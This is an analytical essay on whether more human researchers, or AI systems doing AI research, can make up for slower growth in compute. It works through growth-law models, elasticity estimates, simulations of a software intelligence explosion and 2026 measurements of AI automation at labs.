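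Anthropic has grown faster, at 2.7x a year. Its workforce rose from roughly 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Google DeepMind has grown only 1.4x a year, according to the online post *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*.

These figures include all staff, and laboratories have been hiring many salespeople. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs rose within a year from 17% to 31% of open positions at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Even if Anthropic's whole workforce had shifted toward sales as much as its job openings did, its staff outside sales would still have grown about 2.2x a year. Doubling each year is therefore a reasonable guess for researchers too, though no laboratory regularly publishes a count of them.

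### A growth law with people in it

In an appendix to their paper on time horizons, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker add researchers to the growth law for algorithms:

dA/dt = c × (E^(1 − α) × L^α)^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, E is experiment compute and L is the number of researchers. The exponent α is the *labour share*. If it is 0.3, 1% more researchers add 0.3% to research effort, and 1% more experiment compute adds 0.7%. After a period of adjustment, algorithms improve at a steady rate:

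growth of A = r × [(1 − α) × growth of E + α × growth of L]

Ho and Whitfill estimate the labour share from OpenAI's 2024 budget. If markets are competitive and a laboratory spends its money well, each input's share of the research budget should equal its exponent. OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, so labour's share was 41%. Counting only research staff, but including their equity and a broader set of R&D costs, lowers this to about 25%. Ho and Whitfill use a value between these two, about a third.

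Anthropic's accounts give a similar number. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $3.15 billion on staff and at least $5.9 billion on compute for purposes other than serving customers. Labour's share of this spending is at most about 35%. This calculation overstates the share by counting salespeople as researchers and understates it by counting final training runs as experiments.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and a labour share of 0.3. Its experiment compute has been growing 3x a year and its staff 2x, so its research effort has been growing about 2.7x a year (3^0.7 × 2^0.3). Growth in experiment compute then slows to 2x a year. If the staff keep doubling each year, research effort grows 2x a year, and algorithmic progress eventually falls to 71% of its former rate.

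To restore the old rate, the laboratory has to increase its staff about 5.2x a year:

2^0.7 × 5.2^0.3 ≈ 2.7

After three years the laboratory would employ about 137,000 researchers instead of 8,000. That is more than 25 times Anthropic's entire workforce in September 2026. Staff would have to grow 3.6x a year at a labour share of 0.41, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, and 6.8x a year at a share of 0.25. If the laboratory instead hired at Anthropic's recent pace of 2.7x a year, algorithmic progress would fall to about 80% of its former rate, so the additional hiring would recover roughly a third of the loss.

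Hiring on this scale would also cost far more than the missing chips. If salaries stay the same and performance per dollar improves 1.49x a year, the laboratory's research budget in the third year would be about 43 times its starting level, compared with eight times if experiment compute had kept growing 3x a year. So hiring can help with a shortage of chips or electricity, but not with a shortage of money. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker think it plausible that a slowdown in compute would come with a slowdown in hiring, because the same investment pays for both.

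Even growing the research staff 5.2x a year would only maintain the pace of algorithmic progress. Final training runs would still grow more slowly, and researchers can't directly replace that compute. If growth in training compute also slowed from 3x to 2x a year, algorithms would have to improve faster than before to keep effective compute on its old path. With Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 0.95 for the returns to research, the staff would have to grow about 21x a year to achieve this.

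Whitfill, Snodin and Becker calculate that if compute growth halves while OpenAI's staff keep growing 1.6x a year, the growth rate of the time horizon falls by about 45% instead of 50%. They use 0.67 for the labour share, but in the essay they cite, 0.67 is the compute share. The mix-up makes little difference. If compute had been growing 4x a year, the growth rate would fall by 43% with their value and by 47% with a labour share of 0.33.

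### What AI researchers expect from more staff

The AI Futures Model's developers estimate from their surveys and interviews that 100 times as much coding labour would give a laboratory about twice the research effort. They raise this to three times in a rough calculation, to allow for more researchers as well as more programmers. On that basis, ten times the staff gives 1.7 times the research effort, compared with 2.5 times for ten times the experiment compute.

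With these values, the example laboratory with 1,000 researchers would need to grow its staff 3.9x a year, which is within the range derived from Ho and Whitfill's budget shares. The agreement between two such different methods is somewhat reassuring, although both describe laboratories with close to their present mix of people and chips.

In the full model, coding labour alone can raise research effort at most 15-fold, however much of it the laboratory has. The growth law above has no such limit, because under that law enough people can make up for any shortage of compute.

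### How easily people replace chips

Economists describe this difference with the *elasticity of substitution* (σ), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a lab minimising its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. If σ is 1, the growth law above applies. If σ is above 1, researchers can eventually replace compute altogether. If σ is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits how fast research can go, even with unlimited researchers.

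In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calculates these limits for a laboratory where both inputs start out equally important. At an elasticity of 0.71, close to one study's estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing, unlimited labour makes progress only about six times as fast. At 0.83, the limit is 32 times. By the same formula, a 15-fold limit corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.8.

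The table uses these elasticities to show how large the example laboratory's staff must be, relative to the start, to keep research effort on its old path after growth in experiment compute slows from 3x to 2x a year.

| Years after the slowdown | Staff without a slowdown | Staff needed at σ = 1 | At σ = 0.83 | At σ = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2x | 5.2x | 5.5x | 5.9x |
| 2 | 4x | 27x | 34x | 54x |
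| 3 | 8x | 137x | 270x | 2,500x |
| 4 | 16x | 700x | 2,900x | no number is enough |

The elasticity hardly matters in the first year, because the laboratory is still close to its usual mix of people and chips. By the fourth year, it determines whether hiring could make up for slower compute growth even in principle. Well before then, however, the laboratory would need more researchers than it could realistically hire, whichever of the three values is used.

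### Two estimates from the same data

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity for AI laboratories themselves. Whitfill and Wu gathered 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, covering headcount, pay, the rental price of chips and the compute used. They assumed that each laboratory chose the cheapest mix of people and chips for its research, and measured how compute per employee changed as pay rose relative to the price of compute.

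With compute measured in FLOP, the estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which would make staff and compute strong substitutes. As compute became far cheaper relative to staff, laboratories bought so much more of it that staff made up a smaller share of their costs.

But researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models, and those models have been growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore made another estimate that replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. The elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

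The estimates differ because compute got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. If the price of compute falls tenfold while frontier training runs grow to use 100 times as much of it, an experiment that uses 1% of a frontier run's compute costs ten times as much as before. If laboratories spend a growing share of their money on such experiments despite the higher cost, that suggests they can't easily use more researchers instead.

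Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year spent one dollar on research compute for every three dollars on training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. In their data, the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run therefore never changes. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate based on such experiments badly wrong. That estimate fits the data closely, with an R² of 0.98, but this is partly because training compute appears on both sides of the equation.

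The estimate of 2.58 is also sensitive to the data and method. It falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 if Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. They describe their results as qualitatively similar in all these checks, but 0.89 is slightly below 1, so it is no longer evidence that people and chips are substitutes. The estimate based on near-frontier experiments stays near or below zero in every check.

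Whitfill and Wu don't say which version is right, but they point out that if raw compute were the correct measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result. It changed the result completely, which is a reason to take frontier-scale experiments seriously despite the poor data.

### Can laboratories manage with smaller experiments?

Davidson thinks compute limits research less than the manufacturing figures suggest. He considers an elasticity between 0.83 and 1 most likely, because AI researchers can save compute in ways that have no equivalent in a factory. They can test ideas on small models and extrapolate to large ones, design each experiment more carefully, and stop it early if it is going badly. And if better algorithms make training twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability.

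One objection is that researchers don't want to keep studying models of the same ability. Davidson replies that if experiments close in size to the largest training runs were essential, algorithmic progress should already have slowed. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past decade, so the world can now run fewer experiments of that size.

This reply is less convincing for the leading laboratories than for the world as a whole. OpenAI's total compute has grown almost as fast as the compute used in frontier training runs. GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, so OpenAI could probably run more experiments near the size of its newest model in 2025 than in 2024. The laboratories that made much of the recent progress may never have faced the shortage Davidson describes.

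Evidence on algorithms that work only at large scale suggests that small experiments also miss some good ideas. More staff could help a laboratory choose which ideas to test at full size, but it would still need to run the tests to learn which ideas work. This probably matters less for cleaning training data or making code run faster, which need fewer large experiments than designing a new type of network. Davidson argues that laboratories need only one productive route to better AI, and will move their efforts to whichever route needs the least compute.

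He also argues that the manufacturing estimates measure only how firms adapt over a short period. Given longer, firms can reorganise their work around whichever input is plentiful, and long-run estimates of the elasticity are usually higher. A laboratory with too many people for its chips might eventually find methods that make good use of the extra people. But it would have little time to do so, because the table shows that by the third year it would need 137 times its original staff even at an elasticity of 1.

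Time also limits how much extra researchers can help. Ho and Whitfill note that even infinitely many researchers as good as Alec Radford couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish. Some discoveries depend on earlier ones. If ten experiments must run in sequence and each takes two weeks, they will take at least 20 weeks, however many people work on them.

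Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments on the research process would do more to settle the question than further statistical analysis. A laboratory could randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and compare what they discover. It could also test how often ideas that work in small models still work in large ones. But the most informative tests would be at the scale of frontier training runs, and few organisations have enough compute for that.

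### Human and AI researchers

AI systems that do research face many of the same limits as people. They need chips to test their ideas, they have to wait for results, and they may duplicate each other's work. Under the growth law, making up for the missing experiment compute takes the same increase in research labour whether that labour comes from people or AI systems.

A laboratory that hires thousands of people in a year has to train and manage them, and it soon runs out of exceptional candidates. But once an AI system is good enough at research, the laboratory can run as many copies of it as its chips allow. Better algorithms then let the same chips run more copies, which could make progress self-sustaining.

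Automated researchers can also become more skilled and think faster, but estimates of the elasticity consider only the number of workers. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Davidson cites, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee. Eight guesses are weak evidence. The same survey-based approach suggests that 100 times as many programmers would only double research effort. If both estimates are roughly right, better researchers help far more than additional ones when compute is scarce. Laboratories can't hire thousands of people as good as their best employee, but improving an AI model would make every copy more capable.

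On the other hand, AI researchers use chips that could otherwise run experiments. A shortage of chips limits how many AI researchers a laboratory can run, but not how many people it employs. Suppose a laboratory with a labour share of 0.3 moves a tenth of its experiment compute to running AI researchers. Those AI researchers must increase its total research labour by 28% just to make up for the lost experiments. If the laboratory moves half, they must increase its research labour fivefold.

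## Can AI's work on AI research replace growth in compute?

Unlike human researchers, AI systems that find a better algorithm can add to the number of researchers, because a laboratory can use the algorithm to run more AI researchers on the same chips. It can also use the algorithm to train better ones, and in either case they can look for the next improvement. If this feedback loop is strong enough, AI progress could keep speeding up without any new chips. Research effort here means mainly the work of AI systems, and experiment compute stays fixed unless stated otherwise.

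Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates how AI research could speed itself up with the example of an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI systems are twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take two months, three months and four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, it takes a month and a half, and later doublings are faster still. In theory, efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Forethought calls this accelerating case a software intelligence explosion, where software means everything in AI development except hardware.

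### The condition for acceleration

The research growth law shows where the line between the two cases lies. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, research effort is proportional to efficiency, A. Replacing research effort with A in the law and dividing by A gives:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as A rises if the duplication exponent λ is larger than the difficulty exponent β, or equivalently, if the returns to research, r = λ ÷ β, are above 1. Each doubling then takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

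The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a month. Davidson and Houlden use 0.3 as their middle value for λ, because AI researchers partly duplicate each other's work and extra labour helps less when experiment compute is fixed.

| Returns to research (r) | Each doubling takes, at λ = 1 | Efficiency after a year | Each doubling takes, at λ = 0.3 | Efficiency after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
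| 0.5 | twice as long | 13x | 23% longer | 84x |
| 1 | the same time | 4,100x | the same time | 4,100x |
| 2 | 29% less time | infinite after 3.4 months | 10% less time | infinite after 10 months |

The infinite values appear only because the formula has no upper limit, whereas real software must have one. The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, and λ determines how quickly its pace changes. Progress can therefore start very fast even in a loop that slows down over time. At an r of 0.5 and a λ of 0.3, efficiency rises 84-fold in the first year, about sixfold in the second and threefold in the third.

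### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI systems do any research, by comparing how many times efficiency has doubled with how many times cumulative human research effort has. Forethought relies mostly on estimates by Epoch AI, which range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem. The most relevant estimate is 1.4, for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. It measures research effort by the number of researchers in the field, which ignores any change in their average ability.

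These estimates leave out techniques applied after the main training phase and the value of more capable AI researchers. Forethought thinks each could double r, and puts its best guess at 1 to 4. It then lowers that range to 0.5 to 2, because all the past gains came while researchers were getting more compute for experiments.

Davidson and Houlden go through similar adjustments one at a time.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
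|---|---|
| Starting estimate, from image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Techniques applied after the main training phase | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer look for methods that suit ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Improvements become harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

The final value is close enough to 1 that a modest change in any step could reverse the conclusion. For example, the adjustment for more capable AI is a compromise between a factor of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 would lower the final value to about 1.0. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the final value, and estimate about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first.

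### How far and how fast the loop could run

Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after AI systems take over all AI research at a company whose compute no longer grows. At the start, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, and each thinks 30 times as fast. This provides 900 times as much labour, but software progress speeds up by much less because the AI systems share a fixed supply of chips for experiments. In one of their calculations, the faster thinking speeds up progress 5.5 times and the extra copies speed it up a further 2.8 times, which multiplies to about 15. Estimates from surveys of AI researchers ranged from 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden set their central estimate lower, at 8 times, partly because earlier AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements.

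To estimate how far software could improve, they start from human learning. They assume that training the first such AI takes 10²⁸ FLOP, while a person's brain does the equivalent of about 10²⁴ FLOP over a lifetime of learning. Human learning would then be four orders of magnitude more efficient than the AI's training, and they allow for two to six. They add four to ten for possible improvements on human learning, such as better teaching material and learning methods that a biological brain can't use. The total is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

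| Parameter | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of software progress at the start | 2x | 8x | 32x |
| Returns to research (r) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Orders of magnitude before software reaches its limits | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Duplication exponent (λ), including fixed experiment compute | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In about 60% of the simulations, AI advances at least as much in one year as it would in three years at the recent pace. In about 20%, it advances at least as much as it would in ten. These percentages depend on the ranges that Davidson and Houlden chose, which they say involved a lot of guesswork, so they are not measured probabilities.

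In the simulations, r falls steadily as software approaches its limits. In a run with all the middle values, software at first doubles about every 11 days, and the doubling time shortens to just under ten days after eight doublings. By then r has dropped below 1, so the doublings start to slow, and by the end of the year each takes about a month. The total is about 26 doublings, or slightly more than three years of progress.

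The distance to the limits is the weakest of the four estimates, as Davidson and Houlden say themselves. They acknowledge that the gains would be far larger than any in the past. Even the 700-fold improvement in training a model like GPT-2 between 2019 and 2026 is less than three orders of magnitude. If the limit were only that far away, the loop would stop much sooner.

A laboratory can use part of each improvement in training efficiency to shorten training, which reduces the delay from having to train a new model with each new method. Forethought points out that if training becomes 30 times as efficient, a laboratory could finish its training run in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model. When Davidson and Houlden added this trade-off to their simulations, the results hardly changed.

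### Is the loop already strong enough?

AI systems don't yet do all AI research, so these simulations say little about the loop's present strength. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They call the loop self-sustaining if AI progress would speed up with no growth in compute or human labour. This requires:

r × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency > 1

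They take r to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both grown roughly threefold a year. They estimate from the relation between compute and ECI scores that each unit of efficiency, meaning a 2.7-fold increase, adds 6.5 points. The loop is therefore self-sustaining if one more ECI point raises research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Equivalently, a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points, which must make research effort ten times as large to produce the next tenfold gain.

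To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower and was released by Anthropic in February 2025. Studies at the time found no clear benefit from using AI for engineering work. In a more recent Anthropic survey, engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken an almost 12-fold gain.

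The 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, and point out that labour is only one input to research. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, judging by AI laboratories' budgets, quadrupling it would raise research effort only 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

But the recent gain per point could also be higher than the average. Suppose the first 12 of the 16 points doubled engineers' productivity, and the last four doubled it again. The gain over the last four would be 17% per point, which is above the threshold, even though the average would still be 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising and don't rule out that it will pass the threshold soon.

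The threshold is just as uncertain. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, so the loop would already be self-sustaining at 9%. If algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year when training compute doesn't grow, as experiments on small models suggest, the threshold rises to around 40%. Comparing 9% with 15% therefore can't settle whether the loop is self-sustaining, and is mainly useful for showing which measurements would.

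Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI systems rapidly improve one part of AI development while another part stays the same. If two processes each use half of the compute and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, total efficiency only doubles. A similar pattern appeared in a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while people kept finding improvements at a cost of about $2,500 per 1% of extra speed.

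### What laboratories measured in 2026

The laboratories' own figures mostly measure how much work AI systems do, rather than how much they speed up research. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows that OpenAI finds coding agents worth the compute, but OpenAI didn't say how small the share was at the start.

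Some measurements are closer to actual research. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at choosing what to do next in AI research, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. Recent models usually beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on a well-defined optimisation problem, but they often fail at complex debugging.

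Anthropic has also sorted its research and development work into 378 types of task, weighted them by staff time, and rated how far AI has automated each. In its September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of this work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks, and Tadepalli notes that it published only overall shares, so outsiders can't check which tasks AI has taken over.

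Estimates of the actual speed-up are lower than fourfold. Technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. The AI Futures Project estimates a 1.7-fold speed-up in AI progress as a whole. If compute supplies half of progress and its growth hasn't changed, software must be improving about 2.4 times as fast. Spread over 16 ECI points, that is 5% per point, or 9% if duplication reduces the effect of extra research effort as much as Davidson and Houlden assume. Both are below 15%, but they are also averages and could understate the latest gains.

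### Why more capable AI may not be enough

Tadepalli separates two kinds of improvement that a single score such as the ECI combines. In his model, *capability* is the share of research tasks that AI systems can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much research they do on those tasks with a given amount of compute. Getting better at a task they can already do counts as efficiency. He finds that the loop can sustain itself only if both improve fast enough, and that rapid progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other.

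Suppose AI systems can do half of all research tasks. Even if they did those tasks instantly and at no cost, people would still have to do the rest, and with Tadepalli's middle values research effort could rise at most sixfold. Suppose instead that AI systems learn to do nearly every task but still need as much compute to run. If a laboratory's chips can do the work of 1,000 people, and the laboratory also employs 1,000 people, its research effort can't exceed that of 2,000 people.

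Tadepalli estimates separate returns for efficiency and capability, and both have to be above 1. For efficiency, he pools four estimates, ranging from 1.1x to 3.2x a year, to get 2.5x. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories have grown about 2.4x a year, which gives returns of 1.07. For capability, he combines the growth of METR's time horizons with data on how long tasks take people. Each doubling of the time horizon lets AI systems take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to software, which gives returns of 3.45.

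Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations, though he says this is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of them. The loop sustains itself in 0% of the fifth of simulations where efficiency is improving most slowly, and in 85% of the fifth where it is improving fastest. Longer time horizons and higher benchmark scores are therefore weaker evidence of a self-sustaining loop than they seem. A fall in the cost of research that AI can already do would be stronger evidence.

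The efficiency result depends on whether experiment compute counts as an input alongside staff. If it does, research inputs have grown about 3.2x a year, and the returns fall from 1.07 to 0.8. Tadepalli leaves experiment compute out of his model, so it can't show whether a shortage of experiments would stop the loop. The capability estimate also has a weak point, because only 15 of the tasks in his main sample took people longer than four hours. Fitting his curve to all tasks longer than one hour would have given returns of about 1.4, which still meets the condition. His model also assumes some tasks always remain for people, so it doesn't apply once AI systems do everything.

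### How much growth in compute the loop can replace

Below the threshold, the loop makes a given growth in compute go further, but can't replace it. If AI systems do all the research, research effort grows as fast as efficiency and compute combined. The steady-state rule then becomes:

growth of efficiency = r × (growth of efficiency + growth of compute)

Solving for the growth of efficiency, and adding the growth of compute, gives:

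growth of effective compute = growth of compute ÷ (1 − r)

These are logarithmic rates. The table shows how fast compute has to grow to keep effective compute growing tenfold a year, and what happens if compute grows 2.5x a year instead.

| Returns to research (r) | Compute growth needed for tenfold growth in effective compute | Growth in effective compute if compute grows 2.5x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no algorithmic progress) | 10x a year | 2.5x a year |
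| 0.25 | 5.6x | 3.4x |
| 0.5 | 3.2x | 6.3x |
| 0.75 | 1.8x | 39x |
| Above 1 | none, once the loop is running fast enough | speeds up until software nears its limits |

For every value below 1, if compute stops growing, effective compute eventually does too. The formula describes only the long-run pace of progress, and progress could be much faster in the first year or two after AI takes over research.

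Treating research effort as AI labour alone is too optimistic. Ho and Whitfill's estimates, given earlier, are a return of 0.95 to total research effort and a labour share of a third. With these estimates, for effective compute to grow tenfold a year, compute has to grow about 2.6x a year if AI does all the research labour, and about 3.6x if human researchers do it and their number doubles every year. The leading laboratories' compute is expected to grow 2.5x to 3.2x a year, so AI researchers could close most or all of the gap without a self-sustaining loop. But they would have to take over all research labour, which they are still far from doing.

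AI systems can also help by earning money. Cunningham and colleagues add a second loop to their model, in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips. This loop supplies more compute rather than removing the need for it, and they expect it to be slower than the first, at least where it works through the wider economy.

While r is above the threshold of 1, progress can continue without growth in compute, though more chips would still make a laboratory faster. How long this lasts depends on how quickly r falls. In the run with Davidson and Houlden's middle values, r drops below 1 in less than three months, and the long-run pace then depends on growth in compute again.
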